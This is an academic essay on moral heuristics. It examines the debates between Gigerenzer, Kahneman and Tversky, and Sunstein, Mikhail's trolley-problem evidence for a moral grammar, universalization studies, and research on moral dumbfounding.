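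Gigerenzer also thought the heuristics explained very little. If people pay too little attention to how common something is in the population (the base rate), a researcher can say they judged by representativeness. If they pay too much attention to it, the researcher can say they "anchored" on the base rate and did not adjust far enough. With both labels available, a researcher can explain almost any result. Gigerenzer compared such labels to inkblots, and to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because of its dormitive (sleep-inducing) properties.

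Kahneman and Tversky answered part of this objection by arguing that they didn't need to define representativeness in advance because they could measure it separately. In some of their experiments, one group ranked occupations or fields of study by how closely a person resembled the typical member of each, and another by how likely the person was to belong to each. A third group, which knew nothing about the person, ranked the occupations or fields by how common they were. The rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical. They could have differed, so representativeness is more than a new name for the behavior. The same design works for moral judgments, with one group rating how outrageous an act is and another deciding on the penalty.

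Gigerenzer had a point, though, because researchers cannot learn when people will rely on resemblance just by measuring it. Kahneman and Tversky recalled that they had at first expected people to obey the conjunction rule when the two questions came back to back, and were surprised that many still broke it. They could have predicted this with a theory that specified when people rely on resemblance instead of logic.

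In their postscript, Kahneman and Tversky said that Gigerenzer had dismissed the experiment with separate groups because no single person in it had been inconsistent. They replied that the result needs an explanation whether or not it is called an error, and that they had predicted it while he had no alternative. They also objected to his insistence on process models. The Gestalt psychologists' discovery that people see similar shapes as belonging together was valuable, they argued, even though it could not predict how people would group every display. Gigerenzer answered in his own postscript that he had cited half a dozen problems besides Linda in which frequency questions made the effect largely disappear, and he approved of his opponents now calling it an "effect". He couldn't see how anyone would build on ideas that nobody had made precise. He thought an indeterminate theory might be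 worse for science than a wrong one, because nobody can refute or improve it.

Tversky died in June 1996, a month before the exchange appeared in print. Kahneman later wrote in a note to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the evidence for the psychological reality of fast-and-frugal heuristics "remains thin and contested". He said much of the supporting research used computer simulations to show that such rules could work in real situations. This criticism applies Gigerenzer's own demand for evidence about mental processes to his work, but it doesn't make representativeness any more precise.

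### What counts as a moral error

The word-counting problem has a correct answer that anyone can check by counting the words. Sunstein accepts that moral problems usually can't be checked in this way. Baron and other utilitarians, who think the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being overall, may regard the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer as a shortcut that usually promotes well-being but sometimes doesn't. Their opponents can likewise call utilitarianism a shortcut that usually gives the right answer but sometimes goes badly wrong, so neither side will be persuaded by the other's examples.

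Sunstein's least controversial evidence of moral error is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most participants prefer a program that will save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same programs are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die under the second, most prefer the gamble. The programs are the same, so the difference in wording does not seem to justify different choices. However, Sunstein says that framing effects do not involve heuristics. We also cannot tell from the inconsistency which choice is the mistake.

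For most of his other cases, Sunstein relies on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that, other things being equal, the social consequences of the law are relevant to what the law should be. He hopes that nearly everyone can accept this, including people who also care about rights and desert. Matthew Adler, another law professor, pointed out that if the view means only that consequences count for something, a person can accept it and still ignore the probability of detection, because she thinks that giving wrongdoers what they deserve matters more. To call her mistaken, Sunstein needs the stronger claim that consequences often outweigh such considerations, which many people reject. Sunstein conceded that many of his examples won't work if weak consequentialism is "really very weak", but he had a hunch that most people would admit, on reflection, that their intuitions had misfired.

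Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, asked how anyone could tell whether a moral intuition is a shortcut. In a question of fact, the goal is to get the right answer, and a shortcut is a means to it. In a moral question it is less clear what the goal is, which she illustrated with the case of a child who has fallen down a well. The public will spend millions to rescue her but will refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. If people mainly want to save as many lives as possible, their urge to rescue the child is a shortcut that has led them to the wrong choice. But they may also believe that it is wrong to stand by while a particular person dies, and then the rescue follows from their principles.

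Fried's own test is whether someone still values the intuition as an end in itself after examining it carefully alongside their other principles. She thought that at least some of Sunstein's more dubious examples would fail this test. Baron and Leshner found in 2000 that people held values they had described as absolute less absolutely once their attention was drawn to the tradeoffs. This does not prove that the original rule was a shortcut, since people also give up genuine principles under pressure, but it is better evidence of a shortcut than a philosopher's opinion that the rule gives a bad result.

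David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann proposed comparing people's judgments with the reasons they accept. Many people say they want punishment to deter crime, but deterrence seems to have little influence on the punishments they choose. This is a mistake by their own standards, whatever the right theory of punishment is. Sunstein welcomed the idea but wanted to go further, because a person who cannot be embarrassed by this comparison may still be wrong. That is true, but to show it he would again need a moral theory that the person rejects, and the conflict with people's own aims is enough for the purpose of explaining behavior.

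Baron thought that Sunstein should stop looking for neutral ground. He argued that nobody can criticize people's intuitions using a standard that depends on what people find intuitive. A study he ran with Joshua Greene illustrates his point. An extra $1,000 benefits a poor person more than a rich one, because each additional dollar adds less value, or utility, the more money someone already has. Greene and Baron asked people to evaluate distributions of utility itself, which already account for this effect, and people discounted the gains of the better-off a second time. Baron concludes that the same confusion underlies a well-known objection to utilitarianism, that it is unfair to the worst off. Anyone who thinks the worst off should have priority even when all gains are measured in utility will reject this conclusion. Baron therefore also argues that if people care about consequences, they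 should try to correct the intuitions that make consequences worse.

In their 2008 commentary on Gigerenzer, Julia Driver and Don Loeb defended consequentialism by distinguishing a standard of right action from a procedure for making decisions. A consequentialist can say that the right act is the one with the best results and still advise people to follow simple rules, because trying to calculate the results often leads to worse ones. This answers the objection that nobody can do the calculation, but it also means that an act can be wrong by this standard without anyone being able to tell. In a large world, a critic trying to show that a heuristic led to an error faces the same uncertainty as the person who used it.

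The air bag and disease problems avoid this difficulty because the experimenters supply every probability. They are small worlds, in Savage's sense, and Gigerenzer agrees that calculation can work there. Nobody has supplied the probabilities for Sunstein's examples of genetic engineering and cloning, so it is much harder to say that caution is a mistake in those cases.

In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, which appeared alongside Gigerenzer's chapter in the 2008 volume, Sunstein (2005) still insists that moral heuristics exist and lead to moral errors. But he also says that treating moral problems as arithmetic is contentious, and that arguments about moral heuristics are often better off avoiding contentious claims about what morality requires. This makes his position easier to accept but narrower. Without a contentious standard, he can still point to inconsistency and to conflicts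 with people's own aims, but he cannot show that a consistent retributivist who understands the consequences is mistaken. John Mikhail argued separately that nobody can identify moral mistakes without first describing the competence behind people's correct judgments.

### How much the two camps disagree

Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that most of the dispute about probability judgment disappears once the rhetoric is set aside. On their reading, Kahneman and Tversky's central claim is that people get many problems wrong because they rely on heuristics, while Gigerenzer and his allies among evolutionary psychologists claim that people get many other problems right, particularly when the information comes in a form that suits the mind. Both claims can be true. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested a similar settlement in 1996, when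 they wrote that they had no quarrel with Gigerenzer if he meant only that frequency questions *sometimes* reduce *some* illusions.

The two sides are at least as close in moral psychology. Sunstein says that the heuristics he describes work well most of the time, and he doesn't claim that people would be better off without them. Gigerenzer accepts that the ones he describes can produce bad conduct as well as good. Suppose that people who follow a simple rule do the right thing in 90 cases out of 100, and that people who try to calculate the best action do so in 85. Both men could accept these numbers, but Sunstein would study the rule's ten failures and ask whether the law could prevent them, while Gigerenzer would point out that calculating leads to fifteen.

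But Gigerenzer said the aim was to explain why people do well or badly, and this settlement doesn't do that. He thought that counting the studies showing each result would be unproductive. Sunstein's claim that people substitute outrage for deterrence and Anderson's claim that they are keeping to the role of a juror predict the same verdicts in the experiments done so far, but they suggest different remedies. If Sunstein is right, explaining deterrence to jurors might help. If Anderson is right, jurors are already doing their job, and any change should come from the legislature. Gigerenzer is right to demand a model of the process here, though his own four rules have to meet that demand too.

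The two sides also still disagree about norms. In 2000 the philosopher Peter Vranas examined this part of the dispute and thought that Kahneman and Tversky had made Gigerenzer's position sound more extreme than it was. They had accused him of "normative agnosticism", the view that no standards apply to judgments about single events. Vranas took him to be objecting only that they had assumed such standards without arguing for them. Vranas then argued that single events do have probabilities and that the usual statistical rules govern them. If he is right, people who understand the Linda problem as Tversky and Kahneman intended, and still choose the feminist bank teller, have made an error. His conclusion doesn't help with punishment or cloning, where people disagree about what matters rather than how to reason with probabilities.

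Gigerenzer has not accepted the proposed reconciliation. In *The Rationality Wars*, a personal account published in 2024, he writes that Kahneman and Tversky's program turned a theory of consistent choice into a universal norm, although Savage, one of the theory's founders, had rejected that use. He maintains that many supposed biases are signs of intelligence under uncertainty, and that the parties had strikingly different ideas of what the dispute was about. Sunstein could accept much of this and still say that the people who chose the more dangerous car made a mistake, because they were given all the probabilities.

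## The case that moral judgment tracks the structure of an action

Sunstein can call the car buyers' choice a mistake because everyone knows they wanted to survive a crash. In *Moral heuristics or moral competence?* (2005), John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects that Sunstein has no comparable standard for moral judgments. Mikhail borrows his terms from linguistics. Noam Chomsky had distinguished a speaker's competence, the knowledge that lets her tell a proper sentence from a jumble of words, from her performance, what she says on a particular occasion, slips included. Nobody can recognize a slip without some idea of what the grammar allows. Mikhail argues that Sunstein likewise collected errors in moral judgment without describing the moral knowledge needed to identify them as errors.

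The comparison with language is limited because native speakers' considered judgments more or less settle what is grammatical, whereas a utilitarian would deny that people's considered judgments settle what is right. So a theory of moral competence can't show that Sunstein is wrong about punishment or cloning, though it could show that some judgments he would attribute to a shortcut come from a more orderly process. Mikhail gives the example of the law of armed conflict, which forbids armies to target civilians but allows some attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians as a side effect, if the deaths are not disproportionate. He asks whether this distinction is a rule of thumb or part of how people normally understand actions.

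### How people might represent an action

Mikhail's main evidence is the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. In one story, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people accept the first and reject the second. Sunstein doubted that anyone could give a principled explanation of the difference.

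Mikhail thinks that people who hear these stories unconsciously work out the order of events, what causes what, what the agent is aiming at and which effects are bad. They then arrange the parts in a kind of tree, with the agent's plan as the trunk and the side effects as branches:

- Switch: throws the switch → turns the trolley → saves the five. Killing the one man branches off from turning the trolley.
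- Footbridge: pushes the man → causes the trolley to hit him → stops the trolley → saves the five.

A person can then apply general rules to the tree. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) proposes two that lawyers already know. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly touching or striking people without their consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which allows an otherwise forbidden act if the harm is only a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, and the good is large enough. The principle excuses the person at the switch but not the person on the footbridge, whose plan works only if the trolley hits the man.

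Researchers can test whether people represent actions as these trees without asking them what is permissible. "He turned the train by throwing the switch" sounds right, but "he threw the switch by turning the train" does not. People should also accept that he threw the switch in order to turn the train, but not that he threw it in order to kill the man. Such judgments would be good evidence that people represent actions this way, but they wouldn't show that people use the same representation to decide what is permissible.

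*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reports three early experiments with 125 adults. Men and women largely agreed about which acts were permissible, and their answers fit the trees. The answers shifted when the researchers changed a few words to alter what the agent was doing. *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, Sunstein's (2005) reply to his critics, also mentions changing intuitions through modest changes in context and narrative. Mikhail and Sunstein may have different kinds of change in mind. Only the wording changed in the disease problem, but a reader who is told that the victim's death is part of the plan has learned something new about the act, and it may be sensible for her to change her answer.

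Mikhail also argues that the rules are at least partly innate, because children seem to acquire them without being taught. He grants that none of the evidence is conclusive, but thinks that together it gives "at least modest support" to the idea of an innate moral faculty. Most of the experiments address only whether people track the structure of actions, which they could do with or without innate rules for judging it.

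### Victims as means and as side effects

Unlike throwing a switch, pushing a man off a bridge involves touching the victim, using one's own strength, and creating a new danger instead of redirecting an old one. To avoid these differences, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, added a pair of stories in which they tried to change only the victim's role. About 5,000 people visited their website in 2003 and 2004 and read four stories each. To keep one story from affecting the answer to the next, the researchers based their main comparisons on the first story each person saw, which left about 2,600 people for each pair.

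| Agent | What the agent does | Is the victim a means? | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns the train onto a side track, where it kills a man | No | 89% |
| Frank | Pushes a heavy man in front of the train to stop it | Yes | 11% |
| Ned | Turns the train onto a loop, where a heavy man's body stops it | Yes | 56% |
| Oscar | Turns the train onto a loop, where a heavy object stops it and a man in front of the object dies | No | 72% |

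Ned and Oscar each throw a switch to save five people, foreseeing that the train will kill one man. But the share of participants who approved was 16 percentage points higher for Oscar than for Ned. Someone who considered only the number of deaths, or only whether the agent touches the victim, would have no reason to judge their acts differently.

But the difference between Denise and Frank is 78 points. If the separate effects simply add up, the victim's role as a means accounts for about a fifth of it, and contact, personal strength and the new danger must account for the rest. The principle of double effect also gives no reason to distinguish Denise from Oscar, since the victim dies as a side effect in both cases, yet approval falls from 89 percent for Denise to 72 percent for Oscar. Some detail that the principle ignores therefore mattered about as much as the victim's role as a means,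 which the researchers had set out to isolate. Most people also approved of what Ned did, although the principle forbids it.

The averages don't show how many people draw the distinction. Only 5.8 percent of people who read about both Ned and Oscar in one sitting gave different answers, probably because the stories looked so alike. The researchers later contacted people who had read only one of the stories and had either rejected Ned's act or accepted Oscar's. They asked them about the other story, on average 20 weeks after the first. Across the two answers, a third of the 207 who replied accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. That overstates how common the pattern is, because everyone contacted had already given one of the two answers that make it up. If 16 percent of people draw the distinction, nobody draws it the other way round, and equal numbers had read each story, then those who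 draw it would make up about 28 percent of the people eligible for the follow-up, which is close to a third. So perhaps one person in six or one in five treats Ned and Oscar differently.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used a wider range of stories. They analyzed the ratings of 332 people, who judged each act on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar so that his body will slow it down. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and the same lever happens to drop a man in its path. In both stories the agent pulls a lever and a man falls and dies, but participants rated Evan's act half a point worse on average. Participants made the same kind of distinction in all six pairs of stories that differed in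 this way, including one about a speedboat and one about a shark.

The size of the effect varied across the six pairs. Cushman and colleagues divided each average difference by how much that difference varied from person to person, and got values from 0.15 to 0.70, with four at 0.25 or below. Touching the victim mattered more in the boxcar stories, where participants rated pushing the man more than a point worse than dropping him with a lever. Participants also rated harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, by a larger average margin than they rated means worse than side effects.

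Cushman (2014) later described the influence of double effect on ordinary judgment as "Lilliputian", although he accepts that it is real. He adds that most psychological theories treat it as an accidental byproduct of how the mind works rather than a principle people hold. Cushman (2013) had analyzed the trolley cases with a framework that separates the value people attach to an action from the value they attach to its outcome. Pushing someone usually ends badly, so people may have learned to dislike the action itself, whatever it would achieve this time. Few people have learned to dislike throwing switches. This could explain much of the contrast between Denise and Frank. But Ned and Oscar make the same movement, so the framework can distinguish them only if people count "hitting the man with the train" as something that Ned does and Oscar merely allows to happen, and to do that people would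 need to understand the structure of the plan.

A universal grammar should also appear in every population. Hauser and colleagues found the contrast between Denise and Frank in all 33 of the larger groups they compared, which were defined by traits such as nationality, religion, age and education. But these groups overlapped, everyone answered in English, and 2,218 of the 2,646 people who judged Denise or Frank were from the United States. Bago and colleagues (2022) have much better evidence in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, because they repeated earlier experiments in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. In every cultural cluster, people judged an act worse if the agent used personal force, meaning his own muscles, to move the victim. In the United States and other Western countries, personal force made a bigger difference when the agent was using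 the victim as a means. The evidence for this interaction between force and intention was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, where the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

An inconclusive result doesn't show that people in those countries ignore the difference between means and side effects. Still, the factor most likely to be universal is one that any bystander could see, which fits a theory of simple cues at least as well as it fits a moral grammar.

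### Can structure be one more cue?

Gigerenzer could accept all of these results and say that people use a short series of questions, like the one for forgiveness:

1. Will the act save more people than it kills? If not, it is wrong.
2. Does the plan need the victim to be hit? If so, it is wrong. If not, it is permissible.

This gives the same answers as the principle of double effect for Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar. In Mikhail's theory, people also judge an act by a few of its features and ignore the rest, such as the victim's name or the weather, so his theory is closer to a fast-and-frugal one than it first appears. None of the percentages in the table could distinguish his theory from a fast-and-frugal one.

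However, the second question is much harder to answer than it looks. The volunteer choosing between two people could see who was injured, but nobody can see that a man is being used as a means. One way to find out is to imagine the scene without him. Without the man on Ned's track, the train would go round the loop and kill the five, so Ned's plan needs him. Without the man on Oscar's track, the heavy object would still stop the train. To run this test, a person must already know what each part of the scene causes and what the agent is trying to do.

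Even then the test can fail. Suppose a heavy object behind Ned's victim would have stopped the train if the man hadn't been there. The five would now survive without him, but his body is still what stops the train, and if Ned was counting on that, he is still using the man. A person who gets this case right must be considering the plan as Ned understands it. She has to build most of Mikhail's tree before she can answer the second question, and applying the "simple" rule then only means reading off the result.

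A good reply is that a simple heuristic can depend on complex processing. The baseball player's rule is simple even though tracking a ball against the sky takes a lot of visual processing, and Gigerenzer has always said that heuristics draw on capacities people already have. People constantly work out what others are trying to do, mostly for reasons unrelated to morality. If they know the structure of an action anyway, using it as a cue takes almost no extra effort. Both theories could then be right, with Mikhail describing how people arrive at the cue and Gigerenzer describing what they do with it.

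This would be a reasonable division of labor, but it would leave the heuristic with less to explain. The gaze rule is interesting because it replaces a calculation of where the ball will land, whereas the rule about means still depends on an analysis of the action. Gigerenzer also wants to explain moral behavior by the environment as well as the mind, but the environment hardly differs between Ned's case and Oscar's. The cases differ in which object on the track the plan relies on, and an observer has to infer that.

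Further experiments could still test the two-question rule. Someone who follows it should reject Ned's act once she sees that the victim is a means, whether Ned saves five people or five thousand, while someone who weighs the harm against the benefit may change her mind as the number grows. We already know that not everyone follows the rule, because 56 percent of people approved of Ned. A defender could reply that different people follow different rules. If 56 percent always save the greater number, 16 percent follow the two questions, and 28 percent never accept causing a death, this mixture reproduces the results for Ned and Oscar exactly. But it also predicts 72 percent approval for Denise and 56 percent for Frank, when the real figures were 89 and 11. The defender would have to add more cues, and a theory that gains a cue for each new result only fits results that are already known.

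### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

Someone dies in all the trolley stories, but people also condemn acts that hurt nobody, such as taking a single flower from a public garden. They often explain why by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Philosophers call this universalization, and Kant's ethics made it famous. Taken literally, it condemns too much. If everyone became a dentist there would be no farmers, but nobody thinks it is wrong to become a dentist. Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020), in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, avoided this problem by asking what would happen if everyone felt *free* to do it. Most people don't want to be dentists, so the freedom to become one is harmless.

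Their version can be written as a simple condition. Let n be the number of people who would like to do something, and T the number who can do it before serious harm follows. A person who universalizes objects when

n > T

even if only one person is actually going to do it. If a lake can survive ten people using a very effective new fishing hook, and three people want to use it, one fisherman may go ahead. If thirty people want to use it, he shouldn't, although his own catch would do the same small amount of damage in both cases.

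Levine and colleagues tested this with a story about such a hook, varying how many people were interested in using it while keeping the actual consequences the same. Participants found it less acceptable for one man to use the hook when many others would have liked to, and children showed a comparable pattern. Someone who cared only about consequences or only copied her peers would have judged the two versions alike, since the fish survive and the other fishermen behave the same way in both. Wide interest in an act makes it wrong only when too many people doing it would cause harm, and a person has to understand the lake to know whether it would. Adding "many people want to do this" to a heuristic's list of cues would not replace that understanding.

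People also consider a rule's purpose when they decide whether someone may break it. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Edmond Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about cutting in line in places such as a deli and an airport. Whether participants accepted it depended on why the person wanted to go ahead and how it would affect everyone else. A customer who only needs a spoon delays nobody for long, and most of those waiting might want the same favor another day. One could also list these exceptions as cues, such as a short delay or an urgent need. The list would help predict judgments about delis, but somebody would have to extend it for each new kind of line, whereas ordinary people seem to manage new cases without help.

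Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman have since combined these ideas in a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. Contractualists think the right arrangement is one that everyone affected would agree to. Real negotiation takes too long for most purposes, so according to the theory, people approximate its result with whatever method is worth the effort. They may imagine the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way, add up the costs and benefits, or follow a standing rule. "Resource-rational" means that they make good use of limited time and attention.

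This gives heuristics a large role and narrows the dispute with Gigerenzer. He thinks people use simple rules because there is often no best answer that anyone could compute, while Levine and her colleagues think simple rules approximate an ideal agreement with little effort. His argument about large worlds applies to them as well, since it may be impossible to say what rational bargainers would agree to when nobody knows what will happen. But unlike a list of heuristics, their theory predicts when people will drop a rule. It predicts an exception when people can easily see that everyone affected would accept it, as with the customer who needs a spoon. The theory has a weakness that Gigerenzer would recognize from his quarrel with Kahneman and Tversky. Levine and her colleagues can always explain a judgment that doesn't match the ideal agreement by saying that the person was saving effort,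 so they need to specify in advance which method people will use.

### Uncertainty, and the difference between judging and acting

Gigerenzer's complaint that trolley problems leave out uncertainty applies to the footbridge case, where nobody could be sure that a man's body would stop a train. Suppose it would work with probability p. Pushing him would then kill one person and save 5p people on average, so it would kill more people than it saved, on average, whenever p is below one in five. A person could refuse to push for this reason, without thinking about means and side effects.

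The same doubt affects the pair of stories that Hauser and colleagues designed to be nearly identical. Ned needs a man's body to stop a train, while Oscar has a heavy object to stop it. Readers who doubt that Ned's plan would work will approve of it less often. The researchers did find that people made their own assumptions, for instance that a man's body can't stop a train or that the five would hear it coming and escape. The other stories that Cushman and colleagues used make it less likely that such doubts explain the whole effect. It would help to ask participants how likely they thought each plan was to work and compare only those who gave the same answer for both.

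Mikhail defends artificial stories by pointing out that the rest of cognitive science relies on artificial materials. Psychologists have learned how infants understand objects by showing them displays that break the laws of physics, and Chomsky made a point about grammar with the nonsense sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". This is a good defense of using trolley problems to find out which distinctions people *can* draw, but it doesn't show that they draw the same distinctions when they are in a hurry and don't know what will happen. They might then rely instead on something easier to observe, such as whether one person is pushing another.

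Hauser and colleagues also say they are studying judgment, not behavior. Most of their participants couldn't explain the distinction they had drawn between Ned and Oscar, but the researchers still think conscious reasoning probably helps determine what people do, with intuitive judgments as one of its inputs. Gigerenzer wants to explain actions, so a finding about which acts people call permissible doesn't directly contradict him. Someone might sincerely judge that everyone ought to donate their organs, yet never fill in the form. A moral grammar could explain that person's opinion, but something else would have to explain why they aren't a donor, and the default is an obvious candidate.

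## The case that people act on moral reasons

Gigerenzer has some evidence that giving people reasons would not produce many more organ donors. A Dutch campaign sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million, with practically no effect, although only 16 percent of people in a Dutch survey said they were unwilling to donate. He thinks the problem was the default, under which people were not donors unless they registered, rather than selfishness or ignorance.

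But if people also help a friend because he needs it, or turn up because they promised, an explanation that mentions only a default or what their peers are doing may leave out part of the cause.

Even organ donation decisions show signs that people act on moral reasons. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status. More than 80 percent ended up as donors when that was the default, and half as many did when the default was not to donate. But when there was no default, a large majority signed up. Gigerenzer notes that people who override their country's default opt in more often than they opt out. Both patterns make sense if many people think donation is good and some of them act on that belief.

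### What a heuristic account has to deny

The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. A man who has promised to visit his mother may go only because he wants a free dinner. Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action, which suggests a rough test. If A is the action and R is the belief that supplies the reason, then with everything else held fixed,

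P(A if she believes R) > P(A if she does not believe R)

The test is good enough for most experiments, but it isn't perfect, because a belief can cause an action in a strange way. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber realizes he would be safer if he let go of the rope holding another man, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip.

A mother of three who follows the equality heuristic gives each child a third of her free time. Someone who says that she is "just following a rule" could mean that she isn't thinking about fairness at the time, that fairness has nothing to do with why she does it, or that she couldn't stop even if she came to think the rule was wrong. These are separate claims. Suppose she learns that her middle child will end up with less of her attention than the other two. If she starts spending extra time with that child, fairness was probably part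 of the cause all along and she controls the rule, even if she hadn't thought about fairness for years. If she isn't bothered and changes nothing, fairness probably wasn't her reason. If she is upset but can't bring herself to treat the children differently, she doesn't control the rule.

To explain a particular action by a heuristic, Gigerenzer needs to claim only that the facts the rule ignores made no difference to what the person did on that occasion. A mother who follows a rule of dividing her time equally among her three children, for example, gives each a third of the evening even if one of them has an exam tomorrow. Gigerenzer doesn't need to claim that people are unaware of their reasons or unable to control their rules. He thinks people often don't know which rules guide them, but his definition of a heuristic allows for conscious ones. He even suggests that acting responsibly could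 be understood as the ability to choose a proper heuristic for the situation.

She could still have adopted the rule for a good reason, as he accepted in 2023. But he also thinks that theories of moral reasoning misidentify the causes of most moral behavior, and this claim needs more support. If reasons regularly determine which rule people adopt, when they suspend it and when they give it up, then explaining much of their behavior requires mentioning reasons.

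### Rules that respond to reasons

In *Moral heuristics*, Anderson (2005) takes her view of how rules and reasons fit together from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote about "habits" where Sunstein writes about heuristics. In her reading, Sunstein treats heuristics as rigid rules and reflection as a separate process that can overrule them. Dewey thought that reflection always has to start from things people already hold dear, though it may later change them. Anderson therefore sees heuristics as flexible inputs to deliberation. Her example is ancient Athens, where convicted defendants brought their wailing wives and children into court to beg the jurors for mercy. A juror who gave a lighter sentence for the family's sake let pity count alongside his outrage, rather than replacing outrage with calculation.

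Anderson offers this as another interpretation of Sunstein's evidence, not as an experimental finding. But it differs from a model in which the first decisive cue determines the judgment. If outrage is only one input, a juror should give a lighter sentence the more the family suffers, whereas the family's suffering should make no difference to a juror who considers only how outrageous the crime was.

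Other critics emphasize reasoning that happens before the moment of decision. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied in 2003 that earlier reasoning can shape the intuition. People can deliberately take another person's point of view, which changes what they feel, and they can choose which situations to put themselves in. Someone who gives up meat after reading about farms may eventually find the smell of bacon unpleasant. A researcher who studied only her reaction would see a quick feeling and miss the reasoning that led to it.

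Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued in 2009 that the key question is whether people can regulate their automatic reactions. They drew on research into prejudice, which found that people committed to treating others equally can stop a stereotype that comes to mind from determining what they think. Kennett and Fine reserve the term "moral judgment" for what a person would stand by on reflection, and this definition is part of the reason that reasons look more important in their account. But a quick reaction can make someone cross the street even if she would later disown it, and Gigerenzer wants to explain that behavior too.

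Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, went further in 2014 and argued that intuition can respond to reasons by itself. Emotional reactions are partly learned, and people constantly adjust them in light of how things turn out. An experienced nurse may feel that something is wrong with a patient before she can say what it is, and her feeling responds to real signs that he is getting worse. In the same way, someone may sense that a joke would humiliate a colleague and hold it back without deliberating. On this view, following a learned rule can be a way of acting on reasons rather than an alternative to it.

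This is a good reply to the claim that fast decisions can't involve reasons. But people learn from praise and blame as well as from seeing who gets hurt, so someone who grew up among bullies might have learned just as easily to tell the joke. To show that a person's intuition responds to the colleague's feelings rather than to everyone else's approval, a researcher would need cases where the two conflict, such as a joke that would hurt the colleague but that everyone else would enjoy.

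Josh May's 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* presents a dilemma for psychologists who try to debunk moral judgment. Influences that are clearly irrelevant to morality, such as a bad smell in the room, have small effects. Influences with large effects, such as whether someone meant to cause harm, are usually things a reasonable person would take into account. Defaults are a hard case for May because they have large effects, yet a pre-ticked box doesn't seem to be a reason to donate one's organs. A defender could say that people take the default as a recommendation, or as a sign of what most others think is right. If so, the default should lose most of its effect when people learn that an official chose it by tossing a coin.

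### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt's best-known evidence against the importance of reasons comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy held with 31 students at the University of Virginia in 2000. The students heard about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once on vacation. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first 20 percent said this was OK. An interviewer then argued against each reason the others gave, for instance by pointing out that nobody was harmed. By the end 32 percent said it was OK, so about four students had changed their minds. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

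If the students really had no reasons, reasons cannot have caused their judgments. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped mentioning them. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for there being no bad consequences.

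Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the interviewer's counterargument, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs they were dumbfounded, yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer asked 17 students about this inconsistency, all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would occur.

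Some students had also withdrawn reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered, such as that the siblings *could* have been hurt. Driving home drunk is wrong even if nothing happens, so "no harm was done" doesn't refute this reason. Gigerenzer argues that we shouldn't rely on what people say about themselves because they can't explain their moral judgments. These interviews show that people can also have more reasons than they say they have.

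In a third study, which followed 53 students over a semester, 14 accepted both that the siblings' act caused no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still disapproved of the act. In interviews, one of the four changed her judgment, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth still disapproved and could not or would not resolve the contradiction. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

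That figure may understate how common dumbfounding is, because 39 of the 53 students had a reason to disapprove and so could not count as dumbfounded. A more useful comparison, following Davidson's idea, is between the students who had a reason and those who had none. About 36 students disapproved in all. They included 4 of the 14 who had no reason (29 percent), which leaves roughly 32 of the 39 who had one (82 percent). We would expect this pattern if reasons caused the judgments. But Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people who see an act as wrong may quickly infer that it must be harmful, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, researchers would have to change what people believe about the harm and see whether their judgments change too.

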